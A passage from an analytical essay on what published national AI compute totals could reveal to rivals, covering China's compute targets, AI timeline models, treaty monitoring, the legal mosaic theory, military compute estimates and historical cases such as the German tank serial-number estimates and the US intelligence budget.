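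With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. If other Chinese makers added their usual fifth, and imports and smuggling continued, China could just about add the 1.7 million H100e a year the target requires. Epoch AI also calculates an optimistic case, in which Chinese memory production expands about 18-fold by the end of 2030 and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in that year alone. That would exceed the whole 2030 target, so the ministry evidently isn't planning on it.

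A cautious plan and a memory shortage would produce the same target but different totals in 2027. If memory is the limit, the quarterly additions should shrink once the foreign stockpile is gone, though large-scale smuggling of HBM could delay that.

The split between training and inference matters more for timelines than total compute. Xinhua reports that Liu Wenqiang, vice president of a research centre that co-organised the conference where the latest total appeared, expects inference to take 85% of AI capacity in 2030. That would leave about 1,500 EFLOPS for training. If training takes 23% of capacity today, as ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate implies, it uses about 600 EFLOPS. Training capacity would then grow about 1.2-fold a year, more slowly than the total.

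### Growth beside the rest of the world

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. China's 2.5-fold growth in the year to September was somewhat slower than the world's, even if all of it was real.

The difference can be converted into time using the same arithmetic that gave a lag of seven and a half months for a fivefold gap in compute. If American compute triples each year while China's grows 2.5-fold, the lag lengthens by about one month a year. If China's grows only 1.4-fold, the lag lengthens by about three and a half months a year.

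American growth may not stay that fast until 2030. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs have absorbed the compute that others now use, spending would have to more than double each year for the labs to quadruple their compute each year. Comparing China's 2030 target with America's growth in 2025 therefore probably exaggerates how far China will fall behind.

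### From compute growth to dates

Forecasters who start from compute usually project its growth and multiply by expected gains in algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. They then guess how much effective compute a milestone needs and calculate when the trend will reach it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), used the compute needed to train a human brain as its milestone and gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such models, finds that their central estimates move from about 2040 to about 2030 with newer trend data.

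Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year and that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold, so everything else contributes a factor of about 2.5. At that rate the milestone is three years away. If training compute grew only 1.4-fold a year and the other factor stayed the same, the milestone would be more than five years away. If the milestone needed 100,000 times today's effective compute, it would be five years away even at the tenfold rate. A rival that knew exactly how fast compute was growing could therefore still misjudge the date by years if it guessed the wrong requirement.

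Some newer models also include the help that AI gives to AI research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the period between a system that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability F on a scale from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. With his numbers, the progress made each month is

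0.0123 × 10^F × 2^(t/12)

where t is the number of months since the first milestone. The middle term means that research becomes up to ten times as fast as models improve. The last term doubles once a year, because Gan assumes that compute quadruples each year and that quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research. The period lasts 18 months, a figure he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He presents his numbers as illustrations and does not claim that they are estimates.

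Compute growth enters only through the last term, so it is easy to change the rate and solve the equation again.

| Growth of compute per year | Where the rate comes from | Months between the milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Gan's assumption, close to OpenAI's growth | 18 |
| 3-fold | World total in 2025 | 20 |
| 2.5-fold | China's official total, year to September 2026 | 21 |
| 1.4-fold | China's 2030 target | 26 |
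| None | | 32 |

In this model, cutting compute growth from fourfold to 1.4-fold adds only eight months to the development timeline, partly because compute has a weak effect on research and partly because better AI does much of that research.

Compute growth matters more in Gan's analysis of a pause, in which two countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. A follower six months behind that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would reach the leader's frozen level in 12 months. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more chips. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead, the same equations give about 14 months at the start and 12 months after two years. A government could use successive totals to judge how quickly its time to respond is shrinking, but only if it trusts the rest of the model.

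Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give compute a much larger role. They forecast METR's 50% time horizon, the length of tasks that models complete half the time, and derive a rule that its growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. When they applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for models that can do month-long tasks moved from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years.

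In their data, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate, and the horizon doubled every seven months. If that relationship held, a lab whose research compute grew only 1.4-fold a year would double its time horizon about every 23 months. That would be much slower, but a national total that includes inference is a poor substitute for one lab's research compute.

There is little evidence for the rule. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. They also assume that only compute for experiments limits better methods, which excludes the feedback from AI to research that Gan includes. If AI systems are already speeding up research, a rival that relied on this rule would overestimate how much progress slows when compute growth slows.

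Other assumptions can change the dates far more than compute growth does. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder", Gan's first milestone, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model behind such forecasts because changing one of its 33 parameters can move the same milestone from 2028 to 2049. That parameter measures whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and nobody could infer its value from a national compute total.

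### What a total cannot date

A training run uses chips that have already been counted, so starting one does not change the country's capacity total. In the earlier example, the leading Chinese lab used 22,500 H100e for one run, less than 1% of September's official total. A 90-day run could begin and end between two reports and appear in neither.

A rival also cannot tell from a compute total whether research is going well. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. The Huawei chips would have counted fully toward China's total throughout. Totals also don't reveal new methods, as DeepSeek's earlier R1 had shown.

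Totals are also a late sign of a build-out, because they normally count only installed chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory from scratch four to five years. A rival that wants to know China's capacity in 2030 can learn more from the memory plants under construction now than from the next few totals.

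### The rhythm of reports

Frequent reports might still reveal something that single totals do not. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and data centres keep tamper-evident records of chip use. He warns that a series of aggregate reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. He gives no numbers for how detailed the reports would have to be, but the estimates for China allow a rough calculation.

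National capacity totals would show nothing of this kind, however often they were published. National utilisation figures aren't much better. The industry ministry put the utilisation of computing facilities at 71.4% in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). A run on 22,500 H100e would move such a figure by one percentage point at most, and a slightly busier month for chatbots could move it about as much.

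Quarterly totals of training compute would reveal more about development timelines. ChinaTalk's estimate implies that China uses about 10^26 FLOP for training in an average quarter. Qwen3-Max, the largest known Chinese run, used about 15% of that. Swings of that size would be normal, because some twenty labs start and finish runs at different times. A run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would add 60% to the quarterly total and probably stand out, but a rival could not tell which lab was responsible.

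Reports on a single lab would remove that doubt, but the lab's chips are busy whether or not a large run is under way. Suppose a quarter of its research chips switch from experiments, which run at 20% of peak speed, to a final run at 35%. The lab's research use then rises by only 19%, which a busy month of experiments might also produce. Separate reports on each cluster would give the clearest evidence, because a final run would appear as three months of steady, heavy use. A rival would need reports at least every two weeks to date the run's start to within two weeks, and daily reports to follow experiments that last a few days. The 90-day register in the MIRI draft treaty would be far too slow for either, and it records chips, not their use.

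A rival can also learn from old reports. Daley points out that governments have to consider what others may later infer from stored data with better tools. If a rival had fortnightly figures for one lab's clusters over two years, it could match each stretch of steady use with the model the lab later released. After a few releases, it would know the lab's usual delay between the end of a run and a launch, and could use that delay to predict the next launch.

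## How other information makes a total more revealing, and what it shows about military use

A rival that matches a lab's old compute reports with its later model launches learns something neither contains alone. American lawyers call this the mosaic effect, in which facts that reveal little separately can give away a secret when combined. Government lawyers have used the idea for decades to justify withholding information that looks harmless, including the size of the intelligence budget, and a state could use it to refuse to publish a compute total. The argument is sometimes right, since the danger of publishing a total depends on what the rival already knows.

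### The mosaic argument in court

The best-known description of this effect is in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Twenty-seven people and groups that had opposed the Vietnam War were suing the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, for allegedly reading their international messages without a warrant. They wanted to know whether the agency had intercepted their messages, and the judges decided that even a yes or no could expose its methods. If a foreign government had exchanged messages with ten of the plaintiffs, for example, the NSA might admit intercepting the messages of six. That government would know which cable or radio link had carried each message, so it could compare the six with the other four and work out which links the NSA was monitoring. The judges compared intelligence work to "the construction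 of a mosaic" out of thousands of innocuous pieces.

A complete list can be even more useful to an adversary, as the D.C. Circuit's *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003) shows. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators detained more than 700 people on immigration charges, and others on criminal charges or as witnesses. Campaigners requested the names under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. The judges voted two to one to let the Justice Department withhold them. They reasoned that even one harmless-looking name could be very useful to al-Qaeda, and that a complete list would be more useful still. Al-Qaeda knew where its members had been in September 2001, so with every name it could see which of them the investigators had found and which they had missed.

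The standard objection to the mosaic theory is that almost any fact could matter to someone who has the right other facts. David Pozen, a Yale law student whose article on the theory was about to appear in the *Yale Law Journal*, complained in a 2005 radio interview (WNYC Studios, *Sum of Its Parts*) that the argument "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything". The government doesn't have to name the adversary or the other facts, so its opponents have nothing specific to refute. Pozen thought this tempted officials to use the argument when their other reasons for secrecy were weak. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) accepts the theory as a statement of fact but notes that it is usually used as an argument, and an argument for secrecy needs evidence about the particular case.

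Judge Tatel, who dissented in the detainee case, wanted that evidence. He had no doubt that the government could properly withhold some of the information. But the department had treated all the detainees alike, although its own official acknowledged that some had turned out not to be involved in terrorism. Tatel would have made the department sort the information into categories and explain how publishing each one would interfere with the investigation.

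Courts have seldom been so demanding. In 2005 Pozen knew of only one FOIA case that the government had lost after making a mosaic argument. A reporter, Gerstein, had asked for summary statistics on a type of search warrant that lets agents delay telling the target about the search. The government argued that adversaries could study how often agents used these warrants and adapt, but the court ordered it to release the statistics. That April, the Department of Justice (2005) published its own total, which showed that prosecutors had used the power 108 times in 22 months, or about five times a month in the whole United States. No suspect could tell from that total whether agents had searched his house.

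A request for FBI records on how the bureau uses mosaic arguments later ended up in court too. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FBI because it had not explained why it dismissed files that it had first listed as relevant.

A national compute total resembles the warrant statistic more than the list of detainees. The register in the MIRI draft treaty is closer to the list, because it would give the location and chip types of every cluster above 16 H100e. But a suspect has almost nothing to combine with a count of warrants, whereas a foreign intelligence service can combine a compute total with satellite images, customs data and informants' reports. The comparison with Gerstein's case is therefore reassuring only if the service's other information is poor.

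Researchers can test how much a reader infers from combined records. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, invented sixteen companies, each with a public record and a set of private facts, and asked six readers, four of them language models, 128 questions about the private facts. For 56 of the questions, no reader ever gave the correct answer. Always guessing the most common answer got 479 of 1,842 answers right, or 26%, and such guesses accounted for most of every reader's score. When the language models quoted evidence for an answer, they were right in only 49% to 73% of the cases that the scoring could settle.

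The companies were fictional and the readers had only public documents, so a government with intercepted messages would do better. Still, a good guess can be mistaken for a leak with compute too. A rival might assume that China's leading lab has 10% of the country's chips because the leading American lab has about that share of the chips American companies own. If the assumption is right, the rival has guessed the lab's share from American data, and a Chinese declaration has not leaked it.

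### How much a declaration adds

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows when a declared total matters. It assumes that a rival starts from a country's total and estimates each step from there to the capability of the country's best model, making an error at each step.

These errors multiply. If the rival overestimates the country's chips by 30% and the leading lab's share by 50%, its figure for the lab is 95% too high. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so analysts usually measure the spread of such errors as the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. With a spread of 0.25, the true figure has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 1.28 of the estimate, and the top of a 90% range is 2.3 times the bottom. Outsiders' estimates of the number of AI chips inside China are about this uncertain, since the top of the range was 2.6 times the bottom.

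Suppose the spread of everything between the total and capability is 1.0, which gives a 27-fold range. It covers the lab's share, the part of that share in one training run, and the quality of the lab's methods. If the errors are independent, the combined spread is

√(spread of the total² + spread of everything else²)

With these numbers the combined spread is √(0.0625 + 1), or 1.031. If the country declares its total, doubt about definitions still leaves a spread of 0.05. The combined spread then falls to √(0.0025 + 1), or 1.001, so the declaration narrows the capability estimate by about 3%.

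If spies have already cut the other spread to 0.2, the same declaration reduces the combined spread by 36%, from √(0.0625 + 0.04), or 0.320, to √(0.0025 + 0.04), or 0.206.

| Spread of everything else | Combined spread before | Combined spread after | Narrowing | 90% range before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.031 | 1.001 | 3% | 30-fold, 27-fold |
| 0.8 | 0.838 | 0.802 | 4% | 16-fold, 14-fold |
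| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.502 | 10% | 6.3-fold, 5.2-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.206 | 36% | 2.9-fold, 2.0-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.112 | 58% | 2.4-fold, 1.4-fold |

The row for 0.8 is close to the earlier estimate of China's largest training run, whose range shrank from 17-fold to 14-fold when the total was known exactly. To reach 0.2, a rival would have to know the lab's share, the run's share and the efficiency of the lab's methods to within about 12% each, which would probably require a source inside the lab.

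The value of a declaration also depends on how well the rival already knew the total. If the rival had known it only to within a spread of 0.5, an exact declaration would narrow the estimate by 10% when the other spread is 1.0 and by 62% when it is 0.2. A vague declaration helps less. If it left a spread of 0.15, perhaps because it didn't define which chips it included, it would narrow the estimate by 2% and 22%.

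Spying and the declaration together reduce the spread by more than the sum of their separate effects. Starting from 1.031, the declaration alone reduces it by 0.03 and spying alone by 0.71, which adds up to 0.74, but together they reduce it by 0.82. This is because the declaration lowers the square of the combined spread by 0.06 in every row of the table, which narrows the spread only slightly when the other errors are large and much more when they are nearly gone.

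The calculation assumes that the rival starts from the national total to estimate a lab's compute and that its errors are independent, and both assumptions can fail. Suppose the rival has counted the leading lab's chips directly, from photographs of its data centres, and found 180,000 H100e. If it believes the country has 1.8 million, it puts the lab's share at 10%. If the country then declares 2.4 million, the share falls to 7.5%, but the capability estimate doesn't change because the lab still has 180,000. A rival that can watch the important clusters therefore gains almost nothing from the total.

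Daley lists other information that a rival could combine with compliance reports: power consumption, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements. Power consumption and satellite images help a rival estimate the size of the largest clusters, and publications help it estimate how efficient a lab's methods are. Chinese labs publish more about their methods than American labs do, so American analysts probably start with less uncertainty about everything other than the compute total. This is another reason Washington would learn more than Beijing if both declared their totals.

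### What is left after subtraction

A rival can also start with a declared total and subtract the compute whose owner and use it knows. The remainder is compute it has not yet found or cannot explain.

China's official total for the end of 2025 is about 1,608,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's count of legal imports and Chinese-made chips is 1,367,000, which leaves 241,000. This remainder would give an American analyst only a rough estimate of the smuggled chips included in Beijing's total, because ChinaTalk's ranges for legal imports and domestic chips are wide. If the errors in those two figures are independent, the remainder lies between about 20,000 and 590,000.

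Even an accurate remainder would have several possible explanations. It could come from smuggled chips, military systems, data centres the rival has not noticed, many small owners whom nobody tracks, or chips that broke down after the government counted them. The two sides might also have used different dates or different conversions into H100e. China's two official totals for June 2026 differ by 217,000 H100e, which is nearly as large as the whole remainder.

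A remainder is also a poor way to find a site that the state wants to hide, because a government that keeps a secret data centre out of its reports would presumably leave its chips out of the total too. A rival would have better evidence if its own count exceeded the declared total. ChinaTalk's count does exceed it when smuggled chips are included, but that count is too uncertain to show that Beijing left any out.

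A Chinese analyst would find it just as hard to detect secret American compute by subtraction. If Washington declared 17 million H100e, subtracting the roughly 14 million that Epoch AI attributes to five technology companies would leave about 3 million for cloud start-ups such as CoreWeave, other AI firms, universities and the government. A classified cluster of 100,000 would be 0.6% of the declared total. The uncertainty range for Google's own chips alone is 1.4 million, 14 times the size of the cluster.

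Changes in the remainder are easier to interpret, because a constant error cancels out. But to notice a jump of 100,000 chips in one quarter, the rival would have to know that quarter's ordinary deliveries to well within 100,000 chips. It might manage this for a country that imports nearly all its chips from a few suppliers who share their records with the rival. It would be difficult for China, which added between 269,000 and 542,000 H100e in each recent quarter, mostly from its own factories.

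### Totals with one or two large contributors

Subtraction is most accurate when the person subtracting is part of the total. Statistical offices have met this problem in business surveys. Suppose three companies own all the AI chips in a province, with 100,000, 80,000 and 5,000 chips, and the office publishes only the total, 185,000. The company with 80,000 can subtract its own chips and learn that the largest owner has at most 105,000, which is within 5% of the true figure. Statisticians call such a total dominated, and offices have rules against publishing one. Under a common rule, the office withholds a total if the contributors other than the two largest add up to less than a set percentage of the largest, say 15%. Here they add up to 5%, so the office would withhold the total or combine the province with a neighbouring one.

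A national total usually passes this test. Google, the largest American owner, has about 5 million H100e, and the owners other than Google and the runner-up would together have several million more. A total for one region, one type of chip or one ministry could easily fail it.

An agreement could run into the same problem if its members published only their combined compute to protect themselves. If there were two members, each could subtract its own holdings and get the other's exact number. Including the rest of the world in the total helps, but it protects the smaller country better. Epoch AI's count from customs records gives the United States 72% of world compute and China 10%, so out of 20 million H100e they would have 14.4 million and 2 million. China could subtract its 2 million and learn that the United States has at most 18 million, which is 25% too high. The United States could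 subtract its 14.4 million and learn that China has at most 5.6 million, which is nearly three times the true number.

The aggregate total would reveal more about China if Washington's allies, who own part of the remaining 3.6 million, told Washington their totals. Each disclosure would narrow the US estimate of China's total, and if every other owner disclosed, the United States would know China's total exactly.

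### Why a military share is hard to see

Rivals want to know how much of a country's compute serves its armed forces, but a national total is a poor guide because even a small share of the chips can have a large military effect.

ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate counts Chinese military use only within Nick Corvino's 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial systems, the number he trusts least. Military AI leaves almost no public trace, and surveillance may well take up most of the 45,000. Corvino uses a figure of 600 to 700 million cameras for China. Chips near the cameras often do the initial detection, but matching one person across many cameras could require data-centre hardware.

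At Corvino's utilisation of 55%, this work needs about 82,000 installed H100e. His range of 40% to 70% gives between 112,000 and 64,000. His 20% figure for the whole fleet would give 225,000, but it counts chips that are not yet in use. Nobody has published a split between the three uses. If a third of the 82,000 were military, the armed forces would have about 27,000.

| Quantity | H100e |
|---|---|
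| Illustrative military third | 27,000 |
| Surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial systems | 82,000 |
| Difference between two official Chinese totals for June 2026 | 217,000 |
| Width of the outside range for chips inside China | 1,850,000 |

The whole category is about 5% of China's official total for 2025, and the military third is 1.7%. To find the 27,000 by subtraction, a rival would have to account for every other chip in China to within 1.7%. Even the near-exact declaration in the example, with a spread of 0.05, could contain an honest error of 80,000 H100e.

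At 35% of peak speed, these 27,000 H100e would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in a 90-day training run. That is about 20 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, and slightly more than the run estimated earlier for China's leading lab. If the armed forces used the chips to run models instead, a third of Corvino's 45,000 would be running at any moment. At his rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour for each H100, these 15,000 would process a trillion tokens in about three and a half days. For comparison, OpenAI's 200 or so largest business customers each use more than a trillion tokens in a year.

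A total based on data centres would also leave out some of the most obviously military chips, such as the onboard processor of a drone that recognises targets by itself. The armed forces could therefore put much more AI into weapons without visibly changing the national total.

### What would reveal military compute

The easiest way for a rival to learn the military share is for the state to report it separately. Under an agreement, a state's military systems might be exempt from inspection, but the state might still be asked to report their total compute. Or a state might publish both a total and a civilian total, perhaps without anyone considering what the difference reveals. If the two numbers were 1,608,000 and 1,526,000 H100e, the exempt systems would account for 82,000 H100e. This figure is far more accurate than one based on outside estimates because the same officials counted both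 totals under the same rules. Any mistakes they made in counting or converting civilian chips affect both totals equally and cancel out.

The rival could then use the exempt number to guide its search. At 680 H100s per megawatt, 82,000 H100e need about 120 megawatts, and somewhat more with less efficient chips. Analysts could look for guarded sites whose combined power supply could reach that amount. If they knew of two sites that could draw 50 megawatts each, they would still have at least 20 megawatts to find. After the next report they would also know how fast the military share was growing, and a jump from 82,000 to 160,000 in half a year would almost certainly mean a build-up.

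A detailed civilian register could reveal military sites without mentioning them. If every civilian cluster is on the register, a large data centre that appears in satellite photographs but not on the register is either exempt or illegal. Al-Qaeda could have used the detainees' names in the same way, because a complete list shows who is missing from it. The state could weaken this inference by listing military sites under civilian owners, but inspectors would then be entitled to visit them.

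Inspectors checking that a training run stayed below a limit might also learn which facilities do national-security work. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check the run, inspectors might ask about the number of chips, how busy they are, their network traffic and the training job itself, and the answers could reveal the cluster's other uses. Daley's concern is with monitoring inside data centres, and a national total alone gives a rival none of this information.

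Procurement records can show what the armed forces want chips for, which even an exact compute total cannot. The Chinese military and the Pentagon both publish some of their purchases. A tender may name the unit that is buying, the equipment, the quantity and the task, so a rival can tell a server for sorting satellite images from one for staff paperwork.

A Chinese tender for 40 servers with eight of Huawei's 910C chips each would cover 320 chips, or about 250 H100e by ChinaTalk's conversion. An illustrative fleet of 27,000 H100e would take about 110 purchases of this size. If the military advertised all of them, an analyst could quickly add them up. In practice, it would probably keep the most sensitive ones secret, and an institute or a supplier might buy on its behalf. The sum of the public notices is therefore a minimum, and a rival cannot tell how much higher the true total is.

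Contracts for services are harder to convert into chips. Suppose a defence ministry announces a contract worth up to $200 million with an AI company. If all the money went on renting H100s at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, it would pay for about 7,600 to 15,200 of them running all year. But some of it would go on staff, software and security, and a contract worth "up to" an amount often pays less. A rival learns the maximum size of one programme, and perhaps its purpose, but not which chips it uses, since the company may use the same ones for its ordinary customers.

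A rival that combined these sources would use the total mostly as a check. Tenders would give it a minimum size for the military fleet, and a separate exempt category would give it the actual size, if the state told the truth. The total would add only an upper limit, the country's whole stock, which would be of little use to the rival.

### Compute that a state could mobilise

The distinction between civilian and military compute is weaker than it is for tanks or warships. An army that needs more computing power in a crisis can take over or rent civilian data centres without converting the chips. Daley says a rival might learn from monitoring how quickly a state could mobilise its compute. A capacity total measures how much compute there would be to mobilise, regardless of who owns the chips in peacetime.

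The potential increase is large, since ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100e for China is about 67 times the illustrative 27,000. Some of the extra compute would be available without switching anything off. If the industry ministry's utilisation figure of 71.4% for June 2026 is right, about 630,000 H100e were idle on average, more than a quarter of the official total. Much of that capacity is probably free only at night, when fewer people use chatbots, but image analysis and war games can often wait until then.

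How quickly the armed forces could use this compute depends on their preparation. They would need trained models that run on the chips in question, which is harder with a mixed stock like China's. They would also need to protect secret data in buildings designed for commercial customers, with commercial staff. A state that had run exercises on civilian clouds and vetted the operators might manage in days, while one that had not could need months. A rival could learn more about this from tenders for secure cloud services than from compute totals.

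Where chips are located matters more for mobilisation than for peacetime training. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad, and China would probably lose access to most of them on the first day of a war with the United States. The chips in China, which seem to be all that its official total covers, are therefore the better measure of what its armed forces could use. American companies also own many chips abroad, but mostly in countries that would be less likely to cut them off.

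## What earlier disclosures of national totals gave away

Records are now good enough to check what rivals could infer from some of the other national totals that governments have hidden or published. Germany did not tell the Allies how many tanks it was building in the Second World War, and the Soviet Union never declared its plutonium, but analysts estimated both from observable traces. The United States published the size of its intelligence budget, plutonium stock and nuclear arsenal, although some of its officials predicted harm.

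### German tanks

In early 1943, analysts at the American Embassy in London began estimating German war production from the serial numbers on captured equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the method and compares its results with German records.

Factories usually number their products in order, so the highest number an enemy has seen is a clue to how many exist. If the numbers start at 1 and the captured items are a random sample, the best estimate of the total N is

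N = M × (1 + 1/k) − 1

where M is the highest number seen and k is the number of items captured. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) gives the formula in this form. Suppose an army captures five tanks numbered 23, 61, 88, 130 and 150. It has not seen the other 145 numbers up to 150, which makes an average gap of 29 before each captured tank. The last tank built is probably about one more gap above the highest number, at 179, and the formula gives the same answer. With only five tanks the error is large, and the army could be 95% confident only that there were no more than 273. If it had captured 20 tanks and the highest number was still 150, that limit would be 174.

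Each type of German tank had its own series of serial numbers, and each new model began a new block of 100, so factories left many blocks unfinished. Allied analysts noticed because 37% of the Mark I numbers they had seen fell in the lowest quarter of a block and only 18% in the highest. They corrected for the unused numbers, and later relied more on gearbox numbers, which had no gaps.

| Date | Tanks built a month, by German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from other Allied intelligence |
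|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for 1940 but within 10% for the next two dates. The other intelligence estimates were four and a half to eight times the true figure. Informants and prisoners gave so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for almost any output figure. Ruggles and Brodie think that German propaganda after the victories in Poland and France also pushed the guesses upward.

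Shortly before the Normandy landings, the analysts estimated production of the new Panther tank from two captured vehicles. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and every tyre carried the number of its mould. For one manufacturer, the highest mould number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, which suggested 80 moulds. British tyre makers told the analysts how many wheels a mould could produce, which led to an estimate of 270 Panthers for February 1944, close to the 276 Germany had built.

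The method overestimated production of the V-1 flying bomb because the analysts used the numbers on its components. Those numbers implied 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The true number was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly while the component factories kept working. The analysts also underestimated production of assault guns by 71% for 1942 and 62% for 1943, mainly because the men who collected the markings had neglected those vehicles.

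A rival counting AI chips could easily repeat the V-1 mistake. If it estimated Huawei's output from the number of processors made while high-bandwidth memory was short, it would count many chips that Huawei could not finish. Serial numbers, which the MIRI draft treaty calls for where available, could also let a rival estimate total output from a chip register. If a manufacturer numbered its chips in order from 1, and the highest number in a random sample of 1,000 entries was 900,000, a rival could estimate total output at about 901,000, including unregistered chips. Manufacturers can prevent this by using random serial numbers.

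### The US intelligence budget

In October 1997 the director of the CIA, George Tenet, announced that Congress had given the US intelligence agencies $26.6 billion for that year. Steven Aftergood, a campaigner against official secrecy, had sued to get the number. The CIA's *DCI Statement on FY97 Intelligence Budget* (1997) said that Tenet would consider releasing later totals only after checking whether revealing the trend in the totals could do harm. He released the 1998 total, $26.7 billion, but refused to release the one for 1999.

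Aftergood sued again. In *Declaration of George J. Tenet*, filed in April 1999, Tenet argued that a year-to-year change in the total would show foreign governments whether Washington thought its intelligence was good enough. That argument seems weak, since a rise could pay for satellites, salaries or a temporary crisis, and the total does not show which.

His point about Congress was better. The press often reports which programmes Congress is adding or cutting while it debates the President's budget request. If the government published both the request and the final total, an adversary could match the exact difference to those reports. If Congress's only change were to cut one satellite, the difference would be that satellite's price. If Congress changed dozens of programmes, the adversary would learn much less.

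Tenet also feared that the total would help outsiders find where the money was hidden. The CIA has no budget line of its own, and Congress conceals its funds inside the published budgets of other agencies. Suppose an analyst suspects 20 lines in those budgets, worth about $50 billion together, and assumes that each is either all intelligence money or none. That allows about a million combinations, and a total of $26.6 billion would rule out all but several thousand. If the amounts changed a lot every year, a second total would leave a few dozen combinations and a third probably only the right one. So Tenet was right that repeated releases are worse than one. But most budget lines change little from year to year, so each new total adds little information, and the government can defeat the search by hiding money in only part of a line.

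His last argument was that foreign services would no longer have to estimate the total and could spy on something else. This is true of any fact a government publishes, so it can't show that this one in particular should stay secret.

Tenet's choice of which totals to release also revealed information. He had published the 1998 total because it was less than 0.4% above the 1997 total. When he withheld the 1999 total, a foreign analyst could reasonably guess that the change was bigger, particularly as the press had reported emergency funding. China would face the same problem if it stopped announcing its compute total during a build-up.

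In November 1999 Judge Thomas Hogan ruled that the CIA could withhold its budget request information, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *CIA does not have to reveal budget request information* (1999). History News Network quotes Tenet still telling a court in 2003 that releasing the budget total would cause "serious damage", and the agency refused to release even totals that were half a century old. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring the government to publish a total every year.

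The predicted damage has not become visible. Tenet didn't claim in his public declaration that the 1997 and 1998 releases had hurt anyone. In a later case, Aftergood argued that those releases had proved disclosure safe, in a statement published by his employer, the Federation of American Scientists. The harm could have stayed secret, and Tenet gave the court further reasons in a classified declaration. Still, if nearly twenty years of annual totals had exposed important programmes, the agencies would have had a strong case for asking Congress to change the law.

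Earlier opponents of disclosure, such as George Carver, a former senior CIA official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, mostly worried that one published total would lead to growing demands for more detail each year. This worry is more serious for compute, because a rival would learn far more from a breakdown by owner or by civilian and military use than from the total.

### American warheads and plutonium

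The US Department of Energy's 1996 report *Plutonium* stated that the government had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since 1944 and removed 12.0 tonnes, leaving 99.5 tonnes in September 1994. The numbers differ by 0.1 tonnes because of rounding and a few transactions that were still secret. Most modern nuclear warheads contain a few kilograms of plutonium, so 0.1 tonnes is enough for about 24 of them.

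The Department of Energy listed the plutonium at eight sites separately, 33.5 tonnes in all. It gave only a combined total of 66.1 tonnes for the warheads and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles them. This made it harder to work out the average amount in a warhead, which was still classified in 2010.

*Grading the NPR* (2010), by the nuclear policy researcher Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, estimates the average amount of plutonium in a US warhead. By his account, the government in the mid-1990s had declared 46.8 tonnes for a stockpile due to shrink to about 11,100 warheads, or 4.2 kilograms each. Dividing the combined total of 66.1 tonnes by 11,100 would have given 6.0 kilograms, about 40% too much, because that total included plutonium from dismantled warheads held at Pantex.

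Some officials did not want would-be nuclear states to learn the average amount of plutonium in an American warhead. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms as the amount a state needs for one bomb, and an American average of about 4 would show that half as much can be enough. Lewis writes that Dennis Blair, then Director of National Intelligence, used this argument in early 2010 to stop the government from publishing the number of warheads. An Energy Department official also told the Federation of American Scientists that the director had vetoed a release.

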